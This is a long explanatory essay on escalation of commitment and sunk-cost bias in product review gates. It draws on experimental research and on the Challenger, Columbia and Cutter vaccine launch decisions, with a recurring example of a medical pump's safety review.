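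The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue because one has already spent something, which describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it. Arkes and Blumer suggest that people don't want to appear wasteful. In one of their scenarios, a student has heated two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and can only eat one. Most students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 dinner. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of Arkes's later studies on this theme and replicated two. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

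Loss framing comes from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer explain the idea with an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler, about a man with a ticket to a football game in a blizzard. In the example, the pain of a loss is the square root of its size, the ticket cost $9, and sitting through the blizzard is as bad as losing $16. The blizzard alone causes 4 units of pain. If the game gives 4 units of pleasure, a man with a free ticket doesn't mind whether he goes.

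A man who has paid for his ticket feels 3 units of pain if he stays at home. If he goes to the game, the ticket and the blizzard together amount to a loss of $25, which causes 5 units of pain. The blizzard accounts for only 2 of these, less than if he had not already lost the money for the ticket. The game takes away 4 units, which leaves him with 1, so he goes.

This mechanism is worrying at a safety gate because it makes people more willing to gamble. A chairman who feels $8 million down may accept a risk he would have refused at the start. The mechanism also predicts that he will become more careful once he accepts that the money has gone, even if he approved the spending himself. Research on basketball tickets gives this some indirect support. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) reports that attendance was highest soon after payment,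 as if people gradually wrote the price off. The theatre-goers in Ohio may have done the same by the second half of the season.

Nearness to completion is harder to separate from sunk cost, because the two usually grow together. The students who wanted to finish the plane had been told both that the company had spent millions and that the project was 90% complete. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland argued in 1993 that researchers had confused the two, and that some of the apparent sunk cost effect was really a wish to finish. Garland had earlier found that willingness to continue rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent, but either factor could explain that result. A fair test has to vary either spending or completion while holding the other constant.

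Hiding the total spent from a panel might improve its decisions if the problem is sunk cost. It won't help if the problem is the wish to finish, because everyone can still see that the pump is in its box and ready to ship.

The remaining explanation is that people who have invested in a project overestimate its chances. Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate how likely the plane was to succeed financially. The average estimate was 41% among students whose company had already invested and 34% among those whose company had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether people continued because their estimates were higher or raised their estimates to justify continuing. The 7-point gap also seems too small to explain much of the rise from 17% to 85% in the share willing to spend.

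Over-optimism should be strongest when the news is unclear. Consistent with this, Hantula and Bragger found that people escalated after ambiguous early results. Other experimenters have found that people responsible for a project judge the information they already have more favourably, though they don't necessarily look for favourable information. If three alarms in 3,000 stayed silent, a committed manager could read that as a success rate of 99.9%.

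### What the combined evidence supports

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of more than 160 studies to compare how well different theories and individual causes explain escalation. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent money or time, but many studies of this link have the problem that Conlon and Garland identified, and combining them does not remove it.

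Roth and colleagues combined 98 estimates of how past spending affects decisions, from research published between 1976 and 2013. They distinguished decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from those about paying more to finish a project, such as an aircraft. They found clear evidence of a sunk cost effect overall, but its size depended on the kind of decision. For things already paid for, the effect weakened with time.

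A decision to release a finished product shares features of both kinds. The pump company is no longer deciding whether to pay for development, so the pump resembles a ticket that the company doesn't want to waste. But as with an unfinished project, the full return on the $8 million still depends on a further step, which is getting the pump into hospitals. So waiting a few weeks may not weaken the company's attachment to the pump.

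Roth and colleagues also found that the effect was particularly strong among young people and students. Many experiments use students, so they probably exaggerate how much sunk costs influence a panel of people in their fifties. Training in economics, however, did not seem to help. Arkes and Blumer had earlier given the ski-trip question to 61 students in an economics class who had studied sunk costs that term. Twenty chose the more expensive trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

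Experience with the particular kind of decision may help more. Roth and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Garland and others in which people familiar with the decision they faced showed no sunk cost effect. An engineer who has reviewed forty pumps might be similarly resistant, though her experience may help less if the product is the first of its kind.

### From imaginary money to real launches

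Most participants in these experiments risked nothing, and some of the results change when real money is involved. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and then paid to dig for treasure. Most players decided sensibly when to leave, and the cost of the voyage made no difference to their decision. In a large field experiment in Zambia, researchers sold a water purifier to households at different prices, and households that had paid more did not use it more. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed the sunk cost effect in hypothetical stories and the opposite effect in a behavioural task.

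Escalation also occurs in real decisions, not only in questionnaire studies. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial lending decisions at a bank. Closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation, which would be hard to explain if the lenders had been deciding purely on the merits of the loans. But some lenders avoided downgrading a borrower's risk rating when a downgrade would have led the bank to intervene, and they escalated their commitment to those borrowers.

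I would give the bank study more weight than the aircraft story as a guide to safety gates, because the lenders had jobs and reputations at stake and could influence the information the bank used to check on them. A project manager can similarly influence the information used at a safety gate by calling a failed test an "open item". However, loan defaults are more familiar and much more common than failures of a new technology.

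In a staged release, the same people may have to decide several times, and the evidence is mixed on whether repeated bad news weakens their commitment. Armstrong and colleagues cite experiments from 1986 and 1991 in which escalation appeared at first and then faded as the losses continued. But in a 1977 study by Staw and Fox, people invested more in their third decision than in their second. A committed panel may change course at the second gate, but it would be unwise to release a dangerous product on that assumption.

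### What organisations add

Experiments in which one person divides an imaginary budget leave out most of a real project's context. Barry Staw and Jerry Ross tried to fill this gap in the 1980s and early 1990s by sorting the causes of persistence into four groups: the economics of the project, the psychology of the people in charge, social pressure and the structure of the organisation.

Social pressures to persist include rivalry, the need to justify oneself to others, and the admiration people often have for leaders who stick to their course. Structural causes include inertia, departments whose jobs depend on the project, and political support from outside. Sometimes a project becomes so central to an organisation's purpose that nobody seriously proposes dropping it.

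Staw and Ross argue that the balance between these causes shifts as a project ages. People usually begin because the forecast looks good. When results disappoint, pride and the fear of losing face help keep the project going. By the time the losses are too large for pride alone to sustain it, jobs, contracts and alliances may depend on it. Staw and Ross applied this account to the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, whose owner spent more than $5 billion on it but never ran it commercially.

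Like accident inquiries, such case studies usually start from failures, so they show how these pressures can combine but not how often they do. They also make it hard to tell which cause mattered most. If a company has a proud chairman, a large debt and 2,000 employees on a project, all three will seem important after the project fails.

Still, the organisational causes help explain why replacing one stubborn manager may not be enough. The new manager would have less of a reputation to defend, but would inherit the same customers, staff and promised launch date. If he paused the release, he might also get the blame for the delay, while his predecessor kept the credit for the idea.

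Public argument can also strengthen commitment. In November 1981, two US senators defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project then under review in Congress, by saying that stopping would waste the money already spent. Arkes and Blumer concede that the senators may have had other motives, but note that the senators evidently thought this argument would persuade people.

Some people create such commitments deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said the trick was to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed, because once there was enough steel and concrete in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us". The pump company's sales director may never have planned this, but fifty hospitals had already trained their nurses by the time the six people met on Thursday.

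## Why do review gates let troubled projects through?

Projects get harder to stop as they grow, and many companies divide product development into stages partly for this reason. The widely used stage-gate process, which the management researcher Robert Cooper described in 1990, is supposed to catch weak projects before they become expensive. Experiments and company records suggest that review panels often let such projects through, even when the figures they see are bad.

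### Five stages and five gates

*Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) describes Cooper's process as five stages with a gate before each. The stages are a quick assessment of the idea, a detailed investigation that produces a business case (a forecast of what the product will cost and earn), development, testing, and full production and launch. In each stage, people from marketing, engineering, manufacturing and finance work in parallel to gather information and forecast how the product will do. At the next gate, managers use the forecast to decide whether to continue the project or "kill" it.

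The Product Development Institute publishes a version of the review-gate process in which senior managers sit on the panel only for the last three gates. By the time they first discuss a project, it has already passed two gates and has a written business case.

Each stage generally costs more than the one before, so stopping a project early limits the money lost. In an imaginary project that Schmidt used for an experiment, the company had spent $0.5 million by the first review and $15.7 million by the time the product was on sale. The early stages provide information before the company commits larger sums. But this limits losses only if later panels are willing to stop the project; otherwise, the panel that approves the first $0.5 million has in effect approved the full $15.7 million.

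Across the studies that Schmidt reviewed, about 40% of new products failed. This doesn't prove that the gates were too lenient, because a panel that approved only products that were certain to succeed would approve very few.

### A failing sensor at three gates

Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, tested whether managers are more reluctant to stop an innovative project than a routine one. Managers made a go/no-go decision at each stage of an imaginary project to develop either a highly innovative product or a slightly smaller and cheaper version of an existing one. Both groups saw the same forecasts, which fell further below target at every stage. Managers with the innovative product were more optimistic about its chances and more likely to continue.

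Schmidt's dissertation, which Calantone supervised, gives percentages for an experiment with a very similar design. The 285 participants were part-time MBA students with an average of seven years' professional experience. They took charge of a new car sensor at a fictional electronics firm, whose top management required every new sensor to make a profit and win 30% of its market.

| | After first assessment | After development and testing | After launch |
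|---|---|---|---|
| Market share (forecast, then actual) | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| Annual profit | $2.2 million | $0.7 million | −$1.5 million |
| Already spent | $0.5 million | $3.7 million | $15.7 million |
| Cost of continuing | $3.2 million | $12 million | $0.25 million |
| "Go", innovative sensor | 81.7% | 43.3% | about 42% |
| "Go", incremental sensor | 72.0% | 29.6% | about 42% |

The early "go" votes are easy to defend, because a forecast of 28% is only just short of the target and another $3.2 million would buy a better forecast as well as a sensor. "Go" votes at the second gate are harder to defend, because the company would be spending $12 million to earn $0.7 million a year, which would take about 17 years to pay back. Most people voted to stop at that point, but the innovative sensor got nearly 14 percentage points more "go" votes than the incremental one, even though their figures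 were identical.

One possible excuse is that the participants believed innovative products do somewhat better in real life, as earlier research cited by Schmidt had found. But the forecasts should already have allowed for this.

Everyone voted at all three gates, including people who had wanted to stop earlier. After the launch, about 42% wanted to carry on with a sensor that was losing $1.5 million a year, compared with about 36% who had wanted to launch it. This may be because the price of carrying on had dropped from $12 million to $250,000. A panel that considers only the next payment can judge each one reasonable and still end up with a product it would never have chosen.

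Schmidt also varied the source of the forecasts. Half the participants read that the forecasts came from the firm's own salespeople, who had been very unreliable in the past. The other half read that they came from prestigious research firms with an excellent record. The second group had better reason to believe the bad news, but their votes did not detectably differ from the first group's.

### First decisions and first impressions

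People may stand by a product because they approved it, or because they formed a high opinion of it early on and then misread later news to fit that opinion. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) compared these two explanations in *Stuck in the Past*. The second could apply to anyone who saw the first forecast, even if they never voted on the project.

The participants, mostly MBA students, read about a company that was considering spending $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved truck valve. Some decided whether to launch the valve, and were told that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. Others gave their boss an anonymous opinion of the market, then worked on a different project for two years. Both groups later learned that the valve had won much less of the market than expected because of a production problem that nobody could fix. According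 to an analyst's new forecast, the company would do better to drop the valve and sell the equipment.

The figures here clearly favoured stopping, whereas in Staw's experiment nobody could say which choice was worse. Researchers had shown the figures from an earlier version of the case to 20 academic experts, and all of them chose to stop. Of the 130 participants who had favoured the launch, or would have based on their own estimates, 68 (52%) kept the valve.

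People who had made the decision to launch the valve were more likely to stick with it than those who had not. But once Biyalogorsky and colleagues controlled for each person's current opinion of the valve, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The two groups also revised their opinions in much the same way. In both, people who had started with a higher opinion of the valve interpreted the new market share and market growth figures too favorably.

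The participants also changed how important they thought each factor was. The analyst had rated the importance of market share at 70% and market growth at 8%, and nothing in the new information altered these ratings. Yet participants tended to give more weight to whatever had turned out better than they expected and less to whatever had turned out worse. A manager who does this can accept every new figure and still keep his opinion. At the pump meeting, he might agree that three alarms did not sound, then decide that alarms matter less than everyone had thought because nurses check on their patients anyway.

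Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that escalation doesn't require involvement in the first decision. Their results support that, but they don't show that involvement is harmless. When the researchers took people's opinions into account, the estimated effect of involvement mainly became less precise. It barely fell, from 0.85 to 0.80 on the scale of their statistical model. An effect of 0.80 would more than double the odds of keeping the valve, so a larger study might well have found that involvement and opinions both contribute to escalation. Even the less involved group had studied the first forecast closely enough to give an opinion on it, so the experiment doesn't show what a complete newcomer would do.

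Members of a gate's review panel may be biased even if they have never worked on the project. They read the first business case too, and they probably liked it, because otherwise the project would have ended there.

### Three observations at Sony Ericsson

In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) examined how the former mobile phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources to its projects. They made three observations about how projects can escalate through a process meant to keep early commitments small.

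At the early gates, business cases were hard to refute because so much was uncertain. Suppose a team predicts that a phone will sell two million units in two years' time. A sceptic on the panel can doubt the number but has no evidence to disprove it, and the next stage doesn't cost much.

Evidence that could refute a business case became easier to get later in development, but by then people were increasingly focused on finishing the project, which discouraged them from updating the case. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention a similar "completion effect" in research on information technology projects, where people replaced the goal of making money with the goal of finishing. A panel at a late gate may therefore rely on a forecast made at an early gate.

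Some teams revised their business cases downwards. *Stage-Gate Escalation* reports that these revisions drew more attention within the company, and that this attention appeared to make stopping the project less likely. Perhaps senior managers who hear about a problem want to be seen solving it, or assign more people to the project, which gives it more supporters. If those people do solve the problem, continuing was the right decision.

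Klingebiel and Esser replicated the three observations with data from a second company. The timing problem probably applies to dangerous products too, although the evidence comes from only two companies and poor phone sales don't injure anyone. The pump company could easily approve a trial in five hospitals because nobody had evidence against the alarm yet. By the time an engineer had evidence from 3,000 simulated blockages, fifty more hospitals had trained their nurses.

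### The last project the panel got wrong

Members of a real review panel also remember their other projects. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) criticised earlier research for implicitly assuming that people make these decisions in isolation. It argued that a manager who recently approved a project by mistake will be quicker to stop the next one, while a manager who recently held a project by mistake will be slower to do so.

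In their first experiment, 126 managers with experience of product decisions played reviewers at a fictional car-parts supplier. Half read that they had recommended launching a brake sensor, which then missed its targets. The others read that they had advised against launching it, and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar one. All of them then reviewed an airbag sensor that had already cost €15.7 million, needed another €3 million, and was forecast to miss its targets for profit, sales and market share.

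Managers who had made a mistaken hold were about 1.2 points more willing, on an 11-point scale, to recommend further funding than managers who had made a mistaken go. Nickel and colleagues call the effect small to moderate. Their first experiment had no group without an earlier mistake, so it can't show whether a mistaken hold makes people more lenient, a mistaken go makes them stricter, or both.

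Their second study, with 176 managers, looked at the regret people expect to feel. After a mistaken hold, managers strongly motivated by gains expected more regret about dropping another promising project and were more likely to persist. After a mistaken go, managers less concerned with security expected more regret about continuing and were less likely to persist. Managers weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of mistake, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

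The main finding still matters for a safety panel, because the panel's last mistake may have involved an unrelated product. Suppose the pump panel held back a good thermometer last year and a rival took the market. The panel may now judge the alarm less strictly, although the thermometer has no bearing on whether the alarm works.

### How a gate stops working

These studies suggest several ways in which a gate can fail even if everyone attends the meeting and follows the procedure.

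Panels can renegotiate the criteria. In Schmidt's experiment, top management at an imaginary firm required a 30% market share, yet roughly three-quarters of the participants voted "go" when the forecast was 28%, and about 36% did so when it was 24%. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin found in 1997 that even people who set their own rule for stopping may not keep to it. Sometimes a criterion really is wrong and the panel should overrule it. A waiver allows this and keeps a record that the product missed its target. That record is lost if the panel quietly changes "no silent alarms" to "fewer than one in 500", because the product is then recorded as having passed.

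Continuing can also become the default. At an early gate nobody can disprove the business case, so a panel that needs a definite reason to stop will nearly always go ahead. At a late gate such reasons may exist, but someone has to find them while everyone else is trying to finish. The decision depends heavily on who has to prove what. If the pump's engineer must show that the alarm is dangerous, not knowing why it failed weakens her case. Nobody asks the sales director to show that the alarm is safe, although the same gap in knowledge would weaken his case if he had to.

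The panel usually depends on evidence from the team under review. Team members run the tests, write the forecast and decide when to update it, and they may lose their project if the results are bad. Even an honest team that believes in its product may misread new data, as Biyalogorsky's participants did, and then present its interpretation to the panel as a finding. The lenders in the bank study had a similar influence over their own reviews.

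Finally, people tend to treat each pass as proof that the project is sound. How much a pass proves depends on how often unsound projects fail. Suppose 40 of 100 projects have a serious fault, and a lenient panel passes 36 of those 40 along with 57 of the 60 sound ones. About 39% of the projects that pass are faulty, barely below the original 40%. Two more such gates would lower the figure only to about 36%, even if each panel had fresh evidence. If all three panels read the same forecast from the same team, the later passes add almost no evidence, yet people at the third meeting can still cite the two earlier passes in support of the project.

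### What a stricter gate would cost

A stricter panel would make a pass more informative, but it would also stop more good projects. *Get fat fast* examines whether the stage-gate process leads companies to throw out projects that could have succeeded, particularly when people underestimate the workload at the start. An underestimated project falls behind its plan even if the product is excellent, and a panel that judges it by the plan may then kill it.

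Companies rarely find out how often review gates let troubled projects through. Nickel and colleagues cite rates of 40% to more than 80% for mistaken decisions to proceed in specific industries, but note that mistaken decisions to hold are harder to count, since people often recognise them only when a competitor succeeds. So a record of many failed launches and few wrongly cancelled projects doesn't prove that review panels should be stricter.

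In the earlier example, suppose a stricter panel passes 12 of the 40 faulty projects and 45 of the 60 sound ones, so that 21% of the projects it passes are faulty. It stops 24 more faulty projects than the lenient panel, but also 12 more sound ones. The stricter panel is worthwhile if launching a faulty product costs more than half of what a sound one brings in. A phone maker whose failures are cheap and whose successes are very profitable may do better with the lenient panel. For a product that can kill people, the harm from a faulty launch will usually be great enough to justify the stricter panel, provided the panel counts harm to people outside the company.

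The objection also applies more to cancelling a project than to pausing it. Participants in these experiments generally had to choose between continuing and stopping for good, so anyone unsure risked ending a product that might have worked if they chose to stop. The pump panel can pause the project for six weeks and still have a pump to sell. A small company that is nearly out of money may not survive a pause, so pausing could amount to cancelling the product.

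## What happened when launches went ahead despite warnings?

The troubled projects in studies of review gates mostly lose money, but official inquiries have described others that killed people, or could have, after someone had raised a problem. These include the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, a polio vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories, and Boeing's Starliner capsule. In hindsight all four look like escalation, though the four-part test supports that conclusion more strongly for some decisions than for others.

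### Challenger: the evening before the launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal each joint, but cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, compared it to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

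The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony from nearly everyone involved in the decision. On the afternoon of 27 January, the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. At 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began a teleconference with NASA managers in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster programme. Thiokol recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F.

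Before Challenger, the coldest launch had taken place a year earlier, with the O-rings at 53°F. Hot gas had got past a primary O-ring and blackened the grease behind it. That damage worried the engineers, who had no flights at lower temperatures to compare it with, though nobody had calculated that a joint would fail at 52°F. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also left soot behind an O-ring, which seemed to weaken the case against launching in the cold.

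Before the Challenger launch, NASA and Thiokol already had flight records that could have helped to settle whether cold made O-ring damage more likely. The Rogers Commission found that managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no obvious pattern between 53°F and 75°F, and had left out the undamaged flights, which had all launched in warm weather. The main booster joints were damaged on three of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above and on all four launched at 63°F or below.

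If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between warm and cold was chosen after seeing the results. Still, when Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern, this figure would have been a better answer than the one he could give.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later estimated the risk from the records of 23 earlier launches, without using data from the accident. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the O-ring temperature when Challenger launched, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The first figure is rough because it extends the trend 22 degrees below any previous flight. On these estimates, waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced the risk to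 the seven crew members and the shuttle by about 11 percentage points.

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers for not presenting the pattern clearly. *Representation and Misrepresentation* criticises him for judging them without being sure of his facts. NASA's managers had access to the same flight history, so it seems unfair to blame only the engineers, who were trying to stop the launch.

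### Who had to prove what

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules. He said a 53°F limit might prevent NASA from launching until April.

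Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over their objections again, with a sketch and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had presented the recommendation against launching, but he now joined three other managers in reversing it.

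To justify launching Challenger, Thiokol's managers now argued that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary O-ring would seal the joint if the primary failed. But since December 1982, NASA's list of critical parts had included a warning that the secondary might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. Mulloy and Hardy, both NASA managers, thought this applied only in unusual cases. Neither they nor Thiokol's managers had tested a complete joint at 31°F.

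Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening the company was trying to prove that they weren't ready, and it couldn't. Boisjoly noticed the same reversal. As at the pump meeting, the missing data counted against whichever side had to prove its case. Under the usual burden of proof, the lack of data below 53°F would have stopped the launch.

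The next morning, NASA received another warning, this time from Rockwell, the contractor that built the shuttle itself. Ice had formed on the launch tower, and Rockwell said it could not assure a safe flight. NASA went ahead after its engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the vehicle. The ice played no part in the accident. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for seeming to require proof that launching was dangerous.

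Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at about 11:30 that night. He warned Aldrich that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. He regarded that as a matter for his own level of management, which had resolved it. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

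### Was it escalation?

Senior officials such as Aldrich never received the bad news, so their decision does not meet the second part of the test. There is a strong case that Mulloy and the Thiokol managers escalated their commitment. They had approved earlier flights with damaged O-rings, had just heard the engineers' warning, and could have waited. NASA had called off a launch that same day because of the wind. Going ahead was also the worse choice given the records available, although nobody on the call had analysed them properly.

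The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position and recommended launching Challenger at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission's broader case was that managers knew, or should have known, that the booster joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act in time. Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA pushed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, told the commission that his company was "directed to reassess" its data, while Marshall's Lawrence Mulloy insisted that Thiokol itself had asked for the break in the teleconference.

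The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers had followed NASA's procedures, and that years of flights with damaged O-rings had taught them to see the damage as an acceptable risk. In her view, they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken rules to meet a schedule. Some of the testimony supports her. No launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, and Hardy would have accepted a firm "no" from Thiokol.

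Vaughan's account better explains why experienced engineers at Marshall were not alarmed by the warning. It is less convincing on why Thiokol's managers reversed their position within half an hour without new test results. The displeasure of NASA, their customer, is a simpler explanation, although Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him.

### How damage became normal

Vaughan called the longer process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from the design or the rules because earlier ones did no visible harm. The commission's history of the O-rings shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to take a large risk.

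| Date | What NASA and Thiokol found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flight | Neither expected hot gas to touch the O-rings | No damage was part of the design |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into an O-ring | The next top-level flight review did not hear about it |
| Early 1984 | More O-rings were eroded, but a damaged ring sealed in a laboratory test | NASA accepted some erosion on future flights |
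| June 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was eroded too | Mulloy imposed a launch constraint and waived it for each later flight |
| January 1986 | Damage had continued on recent flights | NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch |

Engineers first found unexpected erosion that had done no visible harm. They then looked for an explanation and set a limit. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that the worst possible erosion was 0.090 inches and found that an O-ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Engineers could then compare new damage with that limit instead of with the original design, which allowed no damage. Further flights made the damage familiar, and it became harder to object to something NASA had already accepted several times.

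The O-ring found in June 1985 had eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy treated this as serious and imposed a launch constraint, but each flight could still go ahead if a review concluded that the earlier reasoning held. Mulloy also had the authority to waive the constraint, and Aldrich didn't know it existed.

In December, Thiokol asked NASA to list the problem as closed, while its own engineers were still trying to fix it. When asked why, the engineer who first made the request said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that the entry closing the problem was a mistake.

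A safety check was probably making the joint damage worse. Technicians pumped air between the O-rings to check that they sealed, and the air could blow holes in the protective putty that later let hot gas through. After NASA raised the pressure of this check on the main joints in early 1984, more than half the missions had damage in those joints, compared with one of the first nine. For the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88% as the pressure increased. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because a test at lower pressure might miss a leaking ring.

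### Near misses that look like successes

Each flight with a damaged O-ring was a near miss. In a study published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge such events by asking students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission. The mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

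In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They seemed to feel safer, even though the stated risk had not fallen. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this was a sensible response to new evidence, since surviving a hazard can be mildly reassuring, but concluded that this did not explain their results.

The O-ring record shows why reassurance of this kind can mislead. A flight with a burned O-ring is evidence that the shuttle could survive the damage, but also that its seal did not work as designed. People who count the flight as a success ignore the problem with the seal. Survival is also weak evidence of safety. By the same calculation as for a small first release, 24 flights without losing a shuttle are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12% per flight. Those flights also provide no evidence about a launch at 31°F,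 because none of them took place in such cold.

### Columbia: an accepted problem and a refusal to look

Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia after insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch. The largest piece, roughly 21 to 27 inches long (NASA, 2013), hit the left wing 82 seconds into the flight at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. Columbia broke apart during its return on 1 February 2003, and all seven crew members died.

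Early in the shuttle programme, engineers were extremely worried about foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* notes that parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so delicate that a thumbnail pressed lightly into them left a mark. But foam came off on flight after flight, and the shuttles returned with damage that technicians could repair, so NASA gradually came to treat it as a maintenance job between flights rather than a safety problem.

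The piece that hit Columbia came from a foam ramp near the front of the tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam had come off the left ramp on about 10% of the flights with usable evidence. It happened again in October 2002, three months before Columbia's launch. NASA asked for an investigation but did not classify the loss as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required engineers to resolve it before the next launch. Two more shuttles took off before the investigation was due.

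The schedule gave managers a reason to prefer the milder label. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* reports that NASA had promised Congress it would launch a major part of the space station on 19 February 2004, and that employees told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board the date loomed over the programme. The board wrote of "intense schedule pressure". Grounding the fleet to fix the foam would have put that date at risk.

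Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after Columbia launched, and some wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board's account, published by Spaceflight Now, lists three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers looked for someone with a formal requirement for the images, found no one, and dropped the matter. According to the journalist Furniss, the board chairman testified that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images.

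It is unclear whether images would have saved the crew. The board later judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis might have been possible, but difficult and risky. Some managers thought looking for damage was pointless because nothing could be done about a damaged wing. That reasoning was circular, because nobody would seriously plan a repair or a rescue until they knew the crew needed one.

Columbia's launch in 2003 is a borderline case of escalation. NASA was committed to flying, knew about the foam loss in October, and could have waited. But more than a hundred shuttle flights had survived any foam strikes, so it is hard to show that managers should have expected a disaster on the next one. NASA launched Discovery in 2006 with a similar known hazard, though by then it had inspection tools and a plan for the crew to shelter on the space station.

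The decision not to obtain images fits the test better. By then the managers knew that a large piece of foam had hit this particular wing. Photographs would have required perhaps a few hours of work and some disruption to the crew's schedule. Even a small chance of finding serious damage, and a smaller chance of doing something about it, would have justified that effort. The managers probably didn't feel they were taking a risk, because they already thought of foam as a maintenance problem. The board recommended that NASA set up a technical authority independent of the people responsible for the schedule.

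### Cutter: a warning that did not stop a licence

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. On 12 April 1955, scientists announced that a large field trial had shown it to be safe and effective, and the US government licensed it the same day. One of the six companies approved to make it, Cutter Laboratories in California, had failed to kill all the virus in some of its batches.

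Bernice Eddy, a scientist in the federal laboratory that certified vaccines, had seen a sign of this danger the year before. *The cutter vaccine incident*, an online article of uncertain reliability, reports that she told her superiors in 1954 that some monkeys had become paralysed after injections. Her warning is well known in histories of the episode, but by most accounts it did not reach the scientists who advised on the licence.

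Reports of polio among newly vaccinated children had appeared by 25 April, and Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April. The next day the Public Health Service set up a national programme to track cases. The recall was fast, but it could only retrieve unused doses. Children who had already received live virus could infect their families and neighbours.

Sources give different numbers for the harm, partly because they count different things:

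| Source | People exposed or ill | Paralysed | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocsTeach's *press release statement by the president about the polio vaccine situation* | 200,000 infected | About 164 | 10 |
| *The Cutter Incident*, a later account | More than 200,000 vaccinated, 40,000 cases of polio | 200 | 10 |
| Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident* | More than 250 cases of polio | Many of the cases | Not given here |

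The first figure of 200,000 probably refers to children who received suspect vaccine, since not all of them would have become infected. The 40,000 cases must include many mild illnesses that doctors would not normally report as polio. The agreement on ten deaths is more reassuring than the agreement on 200,000.

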